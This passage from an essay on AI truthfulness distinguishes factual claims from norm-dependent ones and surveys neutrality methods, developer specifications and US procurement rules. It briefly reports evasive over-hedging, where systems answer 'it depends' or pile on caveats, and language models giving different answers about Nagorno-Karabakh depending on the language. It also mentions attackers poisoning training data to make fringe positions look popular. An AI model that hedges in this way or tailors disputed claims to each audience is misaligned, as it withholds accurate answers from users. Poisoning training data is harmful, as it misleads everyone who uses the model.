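Another of Metropolitansky and Larson's ideas is that missing context is a problem only if adding it would change the verdict. For example, "John Smith supports government regulations" may come from a podcast about electric cars, and a fact-checker who doesn't know this may find him opposing regulation of something else and mark the claim false. One could treat definitions as context in the same way. Adding "by the geophysical definition" to "Pluto is not a planet" changes the verdict, so the answer should probably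 mention the definition, whereas adding any of the five definitions of "planet" to "Jupiter is a planet" doesn't change it. Metropolitansky and Larson did not test this use, and somebody would still have to list the definitions.

### Disputed claims with a definite answer

People who disagree about a statement may be following different norms, or some of them may just be wrong. Radharapu and colleagues collected questions of both kinds. Their obvious example of a question without a single answer is whether a hot dog is a sandwich, which does depend on a definition. But their benchmark also includes whether Adam and Eve were real historical figures, and they admit that people may disagree about whether that question belongs there. Whether two such people existed doesn't depend on what any community believes. The judges tended to say no to "Does cranberry juice help prevent UTI?", a question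 about urinary infections that doctors can investigate with trials.

Claims about vaccines show why checkers need to distinguish facts from shared norms. Many people believe that the measles vaccine causes autism, and many others deny it, but both groups mean the same thing by "vaccine", "autism" and "causes". Large studies have compared children who had the vaccine with children who didn't and found no link. If a health agency voted that the vaccine causes autism, no child's risk would change. The IAU's vote on the definition of a planet, by contrast, did change whether Pluto officially counts as one.

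So an AI system shouldn't answer the question about autism with "it depends on your perspective". It can report that some parents believe in a link, but that is a fact about the parents. When the evidence on a determinate claim is weak, the system should express uncertainty, perhaps as a probability, rather than present competing beliefs as different norms.

Other statements about vaccines do depend on norms or values. "The vaccine is safe" requires a view about how much risk is acceptable, because no medicine is risk-free. "Parents should have to vaccinate their children" is a value judgement. A checker can mark the claim about autism false, ask what standard of safety the speaker has in mind, and leave the claim about parents unmarked.

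### Whose norm counts

Many norms are not set by a body like the IAU. *A Practical Definition of Political Neutrality for AI* (Stray, 2025) proposes a method called maximum equal approval for answering controversial questions without choosing one side's norm. Researchers would ask people on each side of an issue whether a proposed answer fairly includes their view among others, even if it isn't the answer they want. The best answer is the one that all sides approve of at the same rate, with that rate as high as possible.

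Suppose 80% of one side and 20% of the other approve of answer A, 50% of each side approve of answer B, and 15% of each side approve of answer C. The rule selects B, because A has the same average approval but favors one side, and C has equal but low approval from both. On a bitterly disputed question, even the best answer may get low approval. Stray guesses that an answer about whether the war in Gaza is a genocide might reach only 20% on each side.

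This works well when the sides follow different norms. Astronomers who disagree about the word "planet" could all approve of an answer that gives both definitions and explains which one the IAU uses. It works less well for determinate claims, because approval measures whether people feel represented rather than whether the answer is true. An accurate answer about vaccines and autism has to contradict one side's central belief, and a vaguer answer might win more approval from that side, even though Stray expects people who value accuracy to reject sloppy answers. Stray would even have a system give the best arguments for a flat Earth to someone who believes the Earth is flat, hoping that the arguments for a round Earth will be more convincing.

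Somebody must also decide which sides to survey. Stray thinks it may be practical to consider only three to five groups, and warns that an attacker could make a fringe position look popular by planting text in a model's training data.

In *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), OpenAI calls its Model Spec a formal framework for how its models should behave. Zvi Mowshowitz's blog post *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0* lists two rules from an earlier version, "Assume an objective point of view" and "Present perspectives from any point of an opinion spectrum". "Objective" has to mean something closer to "fair" here, because if it meant "true whatever anyone agrees to", there would be no objective point of view on when the Second World War began. Stray considers objectivity too incoherent to be a goal for AI, since a system can mislead by selecting among true facts. TechRadar's *OpenAI just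 updated its 187-page rulebook* makes a related objection to the Spec, that deciding which context is important is itself controversial.

Anthropic wants people across the political spectrum to see its model Claude as fair, which is close to Stray's goal, but it measures this with an automated test instead of surveying those people. Among 2025 models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored as more even-handed than OpenAI's GPT-5 and Meta's Llama 4, and about level with Grok 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The result depends on how the automated judge behaves, because a model that answers neutrally can still favor one side when it judges. In its constitution for Claude, Anthropic asks more generally for high standards of honesty and for sensitivity to moral disagreement. Fairness across the political spectrum is of limited help with a question like the start of the war, where the rival answers don't line up with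 political parties.

A July 2025 executive order requires the language models that US federal agencies buy to be "truth-seeking" and ideologically neutral. A December 2025 memo from the Office of Management and Budget repeats the order's requirement that models "prioritize historical accuracy, scientific inquiry, and objectivity" and acknowledge uncertainty when reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. Agencies had until 11 March 2026 to update their purchasing policies. The memo expires in December 2027 unless the Office's director decides otherwise.

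Agencies judge compliance largely from documents. Vendors must supply a usage policy, a summary of the model, guidance for users and a way to report bad outputs. An agency can also ask how a model responds when information is "subject to individual interpretation", and how its scores on ambiguous and straightforward questions compare. The vendor's answers could show whether the model mentions rival norms, but the memo doesn't specify when it should.

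By late 2026 the rules were in force in more than one form. A Pentagon memo of 20 October described compliance as mandatory and gave buyers template contract wording, according to *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* (Harper, 2026). The General Services Administration (GSA), which arranges purchases for other agencies, was less strict. In August, *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (Will, 2026) reported that technology companies had objected to the "unbiased AI principles" in its draft. The final clause mostly drops that phrase and asks contractors for "reasonable efforts" to make a model respond factually, according to *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026). It took effect on 19 October, and the law firm Wiley expects a formal rulemaking to follow, according to its alert *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract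 Clause*.

"Reasonable efforts" resembles the negligence standard in *Truthful AI*, because a contractor is not at fault for every false statement its model makes. But the clause also lets the government test models for truthfulness, "unsolicited ideological content" and "other factors determined by the Government", and stop using them at any time. *Truthful AI* warns that political interests might capture the bodies that judge truthfulness, and here an elected administration controls the judging. Harper reports that the executive order gives DEI (diversity, equity and inclusion) as its example of an ideological dogma, and many Americans would dispute that choice. The clause covers only what the government buys, which limits the harm from a bad standard, but a company that sells the same model to everyone may prefer to adjust it once for all its customers.

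### Objections to naming a norm

Checking statements against shared norms could mean treating a majority's habits as facts. Munn, Magee and Arora (2023) point out in *Truth Machines* that language models tend to repeat whatever is most common in their training text. In one study they cite, a model often answered with a common name like "America" when the correct answer was the much rarer "Namibia". This is a mistake when the question is about a fact, but when it is about a norm, frequency is at least some evidence, since a norm is something a community follows. Even so, a model that always gives the most common answer will leave out the norms of smaller communities.

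The effect could also reinforce itself. Suppose 85% of listeners take "the war" to have started in Poland, and every AI system therefore answers "1939" without qualification. More people will then learn only that date, and 95% of listeners may choose it in the next survey. Evans and colleagues feared this "ossification" of beliefs. They would keep rulings open to revision and let systems propose unpopular views with suitable caution. Naming the norm in the answer also helps, because a reader who sees "by the usual Western dating" can tell that another dating exists.

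Developers choose which questions to include in a test and whose answers to trust, but if they ask for Pluto's radius, their choices don't affect how big Pluto is. Munn and colleagues therefore go too far in endorsing the view that the "ground truth" developers test against is always subjective.

Answers could also vary by country. Stray notes that Google Maps shows different borders to users in different countries, and cites research by Emillie de Keulenaar in which language models gave different answers in Armenian and Azerbaijani about which country Nagorno-Karabakh belongs to. Some variation is harmless. A driver who asks which side of the road to use wants the local rule, and Radharapu and colleagues expect developers in different regions to want different answers about whether drinking alcohol is legal. The answers about Nagorno-Karabakh are more troubling, because each reader may take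 a disputed claim for a settled one and never see the answer given in the other language. A system could tell readers of both languages that most states recognise the region as part of Azerbaijan, which even an Armenian who thinks this recognition unjust could confirm.

Finally, a system that has learned to name norms might answer every awkward question with "it depends". Evans and colleagues note that a system can be perfectly truthful by making no statements. They also foresaw answers buried in caveats, and hoped that irritated users would choose systems that added fewer. Checkers can also treat "it depends" as a claim that may be false. "Whether Jupiter is a planet depends on your definition" is false, because Jupiter is a planet on every definition in use. "When the war began depends on which conflicts you count" is true, but it is useful only if the system can also give the date for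 each way of counting.
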